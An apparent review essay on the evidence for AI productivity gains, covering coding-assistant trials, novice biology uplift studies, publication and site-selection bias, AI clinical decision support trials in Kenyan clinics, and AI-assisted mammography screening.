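Interviews can show that teachers do this work, but not how long it takes or whether they would have been quicker without AI. Teachers also adapt textbooks and worksheets borrowed from colleagues, so they would have done some of the repair anyway. To measure the net time saved, researchers would have to follow teachers with and without AI from planning a lesson to teaching it, and include the work done at home.

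### Practice, agents and longer outputs

A natural objection to these measurements is that the extra time spent prompting and checking is temporary, because people will learn to write better prompts and AI agents will gather their own context, so nobody will have to explain everything in a chat window.

The people who used DALL-E 3 adapted to it within one session, without training. A coding agent can search a project's files and run commands, while a chatbot user may have to find the relevant code and paste it in. Users can also give an agent much more to do at once. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes an observation of 19 developers in which some gave the agent a whole task at once and others split it into simpler pieces.

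But prompting still takes a good deal of time, even for experienced developers using agents. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten professional developers, all daily users of AI coding assistants, in March 2026 as they added features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. They worked for up to two and a quarter hours, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub Copilot, which by then could edit files and run commands by itself.

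The researchers divided the recordings into 14 activities and sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. Writing prompts took between 10.6% and 17.5% of the session, depending on the group. After the researchers removed duplicates and a few irrelevant messages, 380 prompts remained, or 38 per developer. This is roughly one every three and a half minutes in a full session, so the developers kept prompting the agent instead of describing the job once and leaving it to work. They also started with a written description of everything the software had to do, which someone at a real company would have had to write.

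The time developers spend waiting seems to have grown since 2022. The developers spent about 19% of the session on average watching the agent work, with group averages from 11% to 38%, whereas waiting for Copilot's suggestions took 4.2% in 2022. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a developer who watches an agent may also be checking what it does. As with the analyst's 45-minute wait, developers could spend some of this time on other work.

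Checking, by contrast, takes longer the more the AI produces. Suppose the analyst asks for a document ten times as long as the usual report. Describing it might take 10 minutes instead of 6, but checking it with the same care would take 100 minutes instead of 10. The total would rise from 16 minutes to 110, and prompting would fall from 38% of the analyst's time to 9%. Checking could take even longer than this, because a claim on one page may contradict another 30 pages later.

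Automatic tests can keep checking time from growing with the length of the output. Qiao and colleagues supplied 136 tests that the developers could run at any time, and running them takes little more of a person's time for 5,000 lines of code than for 50. At work, someone has to write such tests first, though a team can then reuse them. There may be no similar tests for a legal brief or a lesson plan.

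Users can also ask the agent to check its own work. In this small sample, the groups that did so most often spent the least time running tests themselves. One developer asked for checks in 29.5% of prompts and passed 112 of the 136 tests, but could not explain the solution at all. The developer told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but could explain the code well. These are single cases, and the study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the agent caused either result.

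The first of these developers did very well when measured by time. But if the code later breaks in a way that the tests don't cover, someone will have to read it then. The programmers who put off checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022 often came back to them within seconds, while the code was still on the screen. When an agent writes the code, a colleague who has never seen it may have to read it months later, and a study that ends with the session won't include that time.

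## Randomised trials of the same tools in the laboratory and at work

Studies of prompting and checking can show how people spend their time, but most can't show whether they would have finished sooner without AI. Programming has some of the best evidence on this, because researchers have tested coding assistants both in laboratories, where everyone does the same exercise, and on programmers' real work.

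*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies, ten of them randomised. On average, AI raised productivity by a g of 0.33 (interval 0.09 to 0.58), but the gain was much larger in laboratories than elsewhere. In the table, a commit is a saved change to a project's code.

| Setting | Estimates | Average g | Outcome measured | Estimates with a high or serious risk of bias |
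|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | Time (7) | 7 |
| Companies | 4 | 0.19 | Commits (2), time (1), lines of code (1) | 2 |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | Commits (4), time (1) | 1 |

The setting accounts for about 36% of the variation between the estimates, and only the laboratory average differs significantly from zero. However, the evidence is too thin and too mixed to conclude from this that coding assistants help a lot in experiments and hardly at all in practice.

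The average of 0.19 is very imprecise because it rests on only four estimates from companies. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which almost reaches the laboratory average. The three studies behind those four estimates did find benefits. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) lists their headline results as 21% faster work, 26% more output and 55% more output.

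The studies also differ in much more than their setting. All the laboratory studies timed people on a set exercise, and some used students or beginners. Most of the others counted commits or lines of code. As with the police reports, the same gain produces a smaller g when results vary more, and commit counts presumably vary enormously between quiet and busy projects. Two of the five open-source estimates come from a study that Becker and colleagues list as finding 37% more output, yet the open-source average is almost zero.

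Maier and colleagues also rated all seven laboratory estimates as having a high risk of bias. Common problems across the studies were the lack of a preregistered plan and, where the same people worked both with and without AI, a failure to account for carryover between the two conditions. The ten higher-risk estimates averaged 0.50, and the six lower-risk ones, none of which came from a laboratory, averaged 0.08. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but weaker methods could explain part of why the laboratory estimates were larger.

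The average barely changed as Maier and colleagues added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. That seems premature, because a running average changes slowly, the newer studies include more fieldwork, and at least nine of the 16 estimates come from tools built on GPT-3.5 or older models.

### Copilot at three companies

The largest trials at work used GitHub Copilot, the assistant from the 2022 recordings. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large American company. The companies ran the experiments as part of their ordinary business and gave a random subset of their developers access to the tool. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives a 95% interval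 of about 6% to 46%. Each trial was noisy, and the results varied between companies. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

This is much better evidence about ordinary work than a laboratory exercise, but it isn't independent of the meta-analysis, because it supplies two of the meta-analysis's four company estimates.

Peng and colleagues (2023) tested the same product, Copilot, in a laboratory. They asked programmers to build a very basic web server and showed them the automatic tests it had to pass. Programmers with Copilot took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues point out that few programming jobs look like this, and that the model had probably been trained on a lot of similar code.

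Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending 21% less time on each, which is less than half the 56% saving in the laboratory. The two results could both be right, because the laboratory task was a well-specified piece of coding, while a developer's job also includes meetings, planning and reviewing other people's code. By Amdahl's law, if Copilot cut the time by 56% on 37% of the job and saved none on the rest, output would rise by 26%.

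The company figure probably overstates the benefit. It applies only to developers who used Copilot, so the average gain among everyone offered the tool is smaller. Cui and colleagues also counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and a developer who splits the same work into more pieces will submit more of them.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR designed its first trial to avoid that counting problem. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

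Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Because the developers had defined the work beforehand, AI couldn't improve the result by increasing the number of tasks. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Using AI was optional on the tasks where it was allowed. When developers used it, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

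The researchers estimated the effect with this equation, where AI is 1 for a task that allowed AI and 0 for one that didn't:

log(actual time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

change in time = eᵇ − 1

The forecast is used to adjust for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder (an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106). Comparing average times without the adjustment would have shown that work took 34% longer with AI. With the adjustment, the increase is 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

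| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

People who did minute-long tasks with a chatbot also expected too much of it, but they had little chance to learn otherwise. The developers had spent many hours using AI on their own work and still believed that it had saved them time. This may be why they kept using a tool that slowed them down, even though they were free to stop.

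The developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings and a few that didn't match the reported times or showed forbidden AI use, they had 84 hours covering 74 tasks. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and a somewhat larger share with nothing happening on the screen.

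Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%. If the recorded tasks were typical, a job that takes 100 minutes unaided took 119 minutes with AI, including about 15 minutes of checking and waiting. The other 104 minutes, which included prompting, were still slightly more than the whole job takes unaided. So checking can't fully explain the slowdown. The AI also seems to have replaced very little of the developers' own work.

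One reason is that much of the AI's output wasn't good enough. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting again. Others said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay so that older data would still work.

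Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the AI's unreliable output, its lack of knowledge about the project, the size and complexity of the code, the developers' great familiarity with that code, and their overoptimism about AI. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers knew best. AI could help a lot on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved three hours. These comparisons split a small sample into even smaller groups, and the researchers call them speculative.

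The same trial shows how much the choice of outcome matters. With AI allowed, the developers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. A company that measured productivity in lines of code would have recorded a large gain, even though the tool made the work take longer.

The developers reported their own times, and about a quarter of them seem to have been faster with AI. They had to break large jobs into pieces of at most two hours, so their tasks were probably smaller and better defined than usual. Several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was helpful. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown whether or not developers had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They don't conclude that AI slows down most programmers, since people who know their code less well or are starting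 a new project may benefit.

### Why the second METR trial is hard to interpret

The tools improved quickly, so METR tried to repeat the measurement. METR (2026) reports data from the second trial, collected from August 2025 onwards, on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

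The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Developers new to the study took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with anything from a sizeable saving to a small loss of time. The original group's change from 19% more time to 18% less is larger than chance alone would usually produce, judging by the intervals around those two estimates. But only ten of the 16 original developers returned, and they may not have been typical of the group.

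METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

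For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour unaided. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so its true average saving is 30%. If the developer leaves the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, a perfectly randomised trial of the remaining six will show a saving of 10%.

The real bias is probably smaller than the developers would guess, because they withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and such expectations were much too high on average in the first trial. The expectations were still somewhat informative. On tasks where the developers had forecast savings of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down, though it didn't produce the forecast savings either. Including the withheld tasks would therefore probably have raised the estimate, by an unknown amount.

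Other problems tend to hide the benefit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI is too low. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. As with the analyst's 45-minute wait, counting all of the agent's running time would understate how much of their own time they saved.

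METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. The times being compared may therefore be for unequal work, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

Based on its conversations with the developers, METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, questionnaires and other data, and a return to tasks set by the researchers. Set tasks would prevent developers from withholding the tasks on which AI helps most, but having researchers choose and describe the work would bring back one of the ideal conditions that the first trial had avoided.

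### Novices in biology

Programmers do nearly all their work on a computer, where an AI can read the problem and change the code itself. Two 2026 biology studies suggest that AI may help much less when the user has to carry out its advice by hand. Both used leading models from around mid-2025 to test whether AI helps novices with tasks relevant to biosecurity.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. As in the medical trial, the models often did better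 alone than when people used them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The novices worked on five tasks in a physical laboratory over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so with AI and five (6.6%) without it.

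Too few people finished the sequence for this result to reveal much about the size of any benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

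The studies suggest a larger benefit on the computer than at the laboratory bench, but the ratio of 4.16 to 1.4 doesn't measure how much the computer-based study overstates the benefit. The tasks were different, and each figure depends heavily on how well people do without help. Going from 5% to 20% correct is a fourfold improvement, while someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double their success rate.

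The laboratory study also had the stronger design. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one group of ten people alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and most of a second group of 47 did a single task. A few participants found some of the questions online.

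Still, a real difference is plausible. In the computer-based study, experts had already written the questions, and a correct answer on the screen completed the task. In the laboratory, the novices had to work out what to ask, notice when the advice was wrong, and do the physical work themselves. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

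The laboratory study wasn't wholly realistic either. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks, gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, and switched off the models' safety filters. But participants could use AI only during their sessions, and heavier users didn't do noticeably better, which may mean that many never learned to use it well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models or more skilled users. For decisions about safeguards, the upper end of the interval matters more than the central estimate, and this trial doesn't rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical task.

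### The choice of sites

Laboratory and workplace results can also differ because of where researchers are able to run their trials. Allcott (2015) studied this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, using 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households across the United States. In these trials, electricity suppliers tested reports, mailed by a company called Opower, that compared households' energy use with their neighbours'.

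The reports cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% at the first ten sites and 1.26% at the next 101. Extrapolating from the first ten trials would therefore have overstated the saving by about a third, even though each trial gave a sound answer for its own site. Allcott adjusted the prediction for differences between the households, such as home size and electric heating, but it was still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high.

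The early sites were unusually favourable. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were quicker to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Suppliers also tended to start with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to save. An earlier experiment, in which researchers hung notices on about 300 doors in a wealthy Californian suburb, found effects three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites.

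Early trials of AI could be unrepresentative in a similar way. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, so Microsoft's developers may have been better prepared to use the tool than those at an ordinary company. But the bias can also understate the benefit. Allcott notes that an organisation keen to test new programmes may already have many good ones, which leaves less to gain. METR's first trial probably made AI look less helpful than it would at an average site. It recruited experts on large, mature projects, and METR's analysis suggests that their familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a junior developer on a small new project would gain.

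In Allcott's data, the randomised results from other sites predicted a site's true effect better than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself, so none of this is a reason to avoid randomising.

### The choice of studies

Researchers and journals also choose which results to publish. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared two sets of trials of nudges, small changes in how organisations present a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. In the trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American organisations that run nudges for governments, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

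DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the difference, or roughly five of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest arises because the two groups tested different kinds of nudge. The difference is therefore not good evidence that nudges lose most of their effect when governments use them on a large scale.

Small trials make selective publication more damaging. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 points, and many researchers test it in small trials with a standard error of 3 points. An estimate must reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published trial that favours the nudge will overstate its effect at least threefold, even if nobody made a mistake.

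The evidence that disappointing results on coding assistants have gone unreported is mixed. In Maier and colleagues' data, as in Vaccaro and colleagues', less precise studies reported larger gains, but a standard check found no missing studies. Small studies are often laboratory studies, so their larger gains could also reflect a real difference between the laboratory and other settings. Eight of the 14 studies hadn't been through peer review, so journals can't have filtered those results, although researchers may have chosen not to write up other results that were disappointing.

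Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, reached a similarly unclear result for a wider range of work. Across 45 studies, they estimated that AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%. One standard correction for publication bias reduced this to 7.4%, while another left it unchanged. They preferred the higher figure. They also found some evidence that AI is more strongly linked to productivity in experiments than in studies of natural events, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. But the experiments they reviewed include trials at work as well as in laboratories, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the gap between the two.

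We can't yet say how much of the gap between a g of 0.73 in laboratories and 0.19 in companies comes from the ideal conditions themselves. None of these trials gave the same developers the same tool for both a set exercise and their own work, which would be the most direct test. Unpublished results are also an obstacle. DellaVigna and Linos knew of academic papers on only 16 of the 126 government trials, and could calculate the true average only because the two organisations shared the complete set. A comparable check for AI would need every internal trial from a group of companies, including those nobody wrote up.

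## Trials in clinics, and the age of the models they test

In 2025, researchers tested an AI tool twice in the same Kenyan clinics, first by counting clinicians' errors and then by counting the patients whose treatment failed. The first study looked like a clear success, but the second didn't show that patients were better off. Research on coding assistants lacks this kind of paired evidence.

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult advises the clinician during the visit, unlike a chatbot that patients consult themselves or software that drafts replies to their messages. The officer types notes into the electronic record as usual. Each time the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software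 sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, which the officer must acknowledge but need not act on.

This design spares clinicians the effort of prompting the AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used an earlier version, which they had to open with a button, in only about 60% of visits.

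### Fewer errors in the records

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 of these visits and marked clinically important errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
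|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so the tool prevented a treatment error in roughly one of every 14 visits.

In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda could tell because the software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red problem unresolved. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in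 the group without access.

The reductions of 16% and 13% therefore reflect both the software and a campaign to get people to use it. Trained and motivated users are one of the ideal conditions, although other clinics could run a similar campaign. It is unclear how much the coaching contributed, because Penda also fixed delays in the software during the first month and the clinicians had more practice by the second month.

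The doctors on the panel saw only the written record. If an alert reminded an officer to write down a question they had already asked, the panel would count one fewer error even though the care was the same. This probably matters most for history-taking, which showed the largest improvement. Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it is unlikely to have produced the result.

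Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

### Treatment failure in the second trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patients' recovery the main outcome. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, with patients randomised in groups according to which of 103 clinical officers saw them, because an officer who had the tool for only some patients might apply what they learned from it to the rest.

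Research staff phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Experienced family doctors judged each case without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failure was rare, this is almost the same as the ratio of the risks, so the central estimate is a 23% reduction in treatment failure. The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so they suggest a benefit but do not establish one.

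The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly in the opposite direction. This is probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The researchers randomised officers, who see different numbers of patients at different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group without AI, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

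Suppose AI cuts treatment failure by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with AI assistance attend the clinic where failure is more common. The combined results could then show more failure with AI than without it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

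Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse with it overall. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, and the researchers' statistical model did something similar. The model also allowed for differences between officers, so a few officers with unusually high failure rates would affect the adjusted estimate less than the raw one.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on the statistical model being roughly right. A second analysis, which also adjusted for patients' age, diagnosis and other details, gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (interval 0.50 to 1.03). It is slightly less reliable because AI can change which diagnosis an officer records. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is less persuasive than it sounds because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

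The earlier rollout may have reduced the difference between the trial's two groups. It ended only four days before the trial began, and officers in the rollout's AI group had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If some of those officers were in the trial's control group, their patients would have benefited from AI Consult even though it was off.

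### What rare outcomes do to a trial

A trial with more than 9,000 patients sounds large, but its precision depends mainly on the number of treatment failures, which was 196. If a and b are the numbers of failures in the two groups, and c and d the numbers of patients without one, then

standard error of the log odds ratio = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For this trial, the first two terms make up nearly all of the total. Even if patients of the same officer were no more alike than patients of different officers, the formula would give an interval that extends about a third above the estimate. If half of the patients had had a bad outcome, the interval would have extended only 8% above the estimate with the same number of patients.

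Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) if AI halved treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The main problem was that the plan required such a large effect. The researchers partly blame the imprecision on a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate was the 2% they had assumed. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 32,000 patients, and correspondingly more officers.

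More serious outcomes are even harder to study. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without it went to hospital or died, far too few to compare. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that detecting a modest effect on such outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients. The research team considered extending the trial but decided against it.

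### Better records and unchanged recovery

The trial confirmed that the records improved. When the expert panel compared 2,000 visits, officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, completeness of notes and treatment plan. Researchers call these ratings process measures because they describe how clinicians worked rather than what happened to the patient.

Some of the improvement may be only in the written records, because officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into them, and a reviewer may credit the officer with reasoning that came from the software. The trial found no clear change in several decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether adults with newly found high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed a real change.

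Even a real improvement in treatment may barely affect recovery. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have an infection that will clear up whatever the officer prescribes. Suppose a treatment error doubles the risk of treatment failure. If AI reduces errors from 57% of visits to 49%, as in the first study, the failure rate falls from 2.0% to about 1.9%, or one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about a million patients to detect that difference.

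The same reasoning suggests that the 23% reduction may be too high. If every failure came from a treatment error, preventing 13% of the errors would prevent 13% of the failures. A larger effect is possible if the tool mostly prevents the more dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do, or if better diagnoses help in other ways. But chance may well have exaggerated the benefit.

Lower spending on antibiotics could matter to a clinic even if recovery is unchanged. Clinics spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics with AI, while running the model cost $0.04. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the $0.04 leaves out the cost of building the software and training people to use it. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

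### From advice to action

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the officers did about them.

| The AI's advice | Share | What the officer did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% | Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% | Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Neutral | 4.0% | Didn't follow it | 23.2% |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% | | |

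The panel rated nearly 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, yet officers followed it fully in fewer than one in five cases. The panel considered the officer's decision to follow the advice or not justified in only 28.4% of cases. Much of the benefit was lost after the AI had given a good answer, as it was when members of the public overlooked the right condition in a chatbot's reply.

Penda's earlier testing suggests some reasons. Advice sometimes arrived after the officer had explained the plan to the patient, when it was awkward to change it. Some officers wrote up their notes later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. The first study's coaching had addressed such habits, but Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care. They acknowledge that uneven use may have reduced the benefit.

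The 19.5% figure probably makes the loss look worse than it was. An officer who follows part of the advice may have followed the part that matters, and an officer who has examined the patient may know something that isn't in the record. The review also doesn't cover problems for which the AI gave no alert.

### Breast screening, before and after modern AI

Radiologists have used software to look for cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays) since the late 1990s. The early versions are a well-known case of good test results that didn't carry over to practice. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 laboratory test, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women with cancers that screening had missed. With software marking suspicious spots, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without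 it. They also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

American insurers paid for the software, and most clinics adopted it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 mammograms from ordinary practice. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the researchers adjusted for differences between the women and found no benefit in any group.

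A likely reason is that radiologists in practice have to dismiss so many false marks that they probably dismiss some correct ones too. About a quarter of the women in the laboratory test had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in practice. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if the software did help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

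The old software did better in a randomised trial in England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). One radiologist using the software found 87.2% of the cancers, against 87.7% for the usual two radiologists, and recalled slightly more women. In that trial, the software replaced a second reader. American radiologists usually read alone, so for them it only added marks to check. This can't fully explain the different results, because software that makes one reader as good as two should also help a reader who works alone. The radiologists' habits may also matter, since American radiologists recalled more than twice as many women and may already have been catching most of what the software marked.

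Modern AI has done better in practice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each examination for risk, and most low-scoring examinations went to one radiologist instead of two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* lists the trial's main earlier results as 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

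Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings and tend to be more aggressive.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

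The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, a limit set in advance. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, just within that limit. Since the AI also saved radiologists a great deal of time, being no worse is enough to make it worth using.

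The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have caused harm. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first possibility, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but hadn't reached the lymph nodes. If that is right, the women screened with AI should have fewer cancers at the next round.

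AI probably did better here than in the Kenyan clinics partly because mammography leaves less for the user to do. The software receives a standard image that nobody has to describe, and the radiologist is already deciding about that image when the advice appears. The AI also took over some of the work, whereas AI Consult gave officers more to read. And the trial measured detection, which is much closer to the software's task than a patient's recovery from a fever.

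### Old models in new trials

MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time there was a newer version of its software. Rigorous trials are often criticized for testing products that nobody would now choose. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The update was better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they had missed, so it's unclear whether repeating MASAI with it would give a better result.

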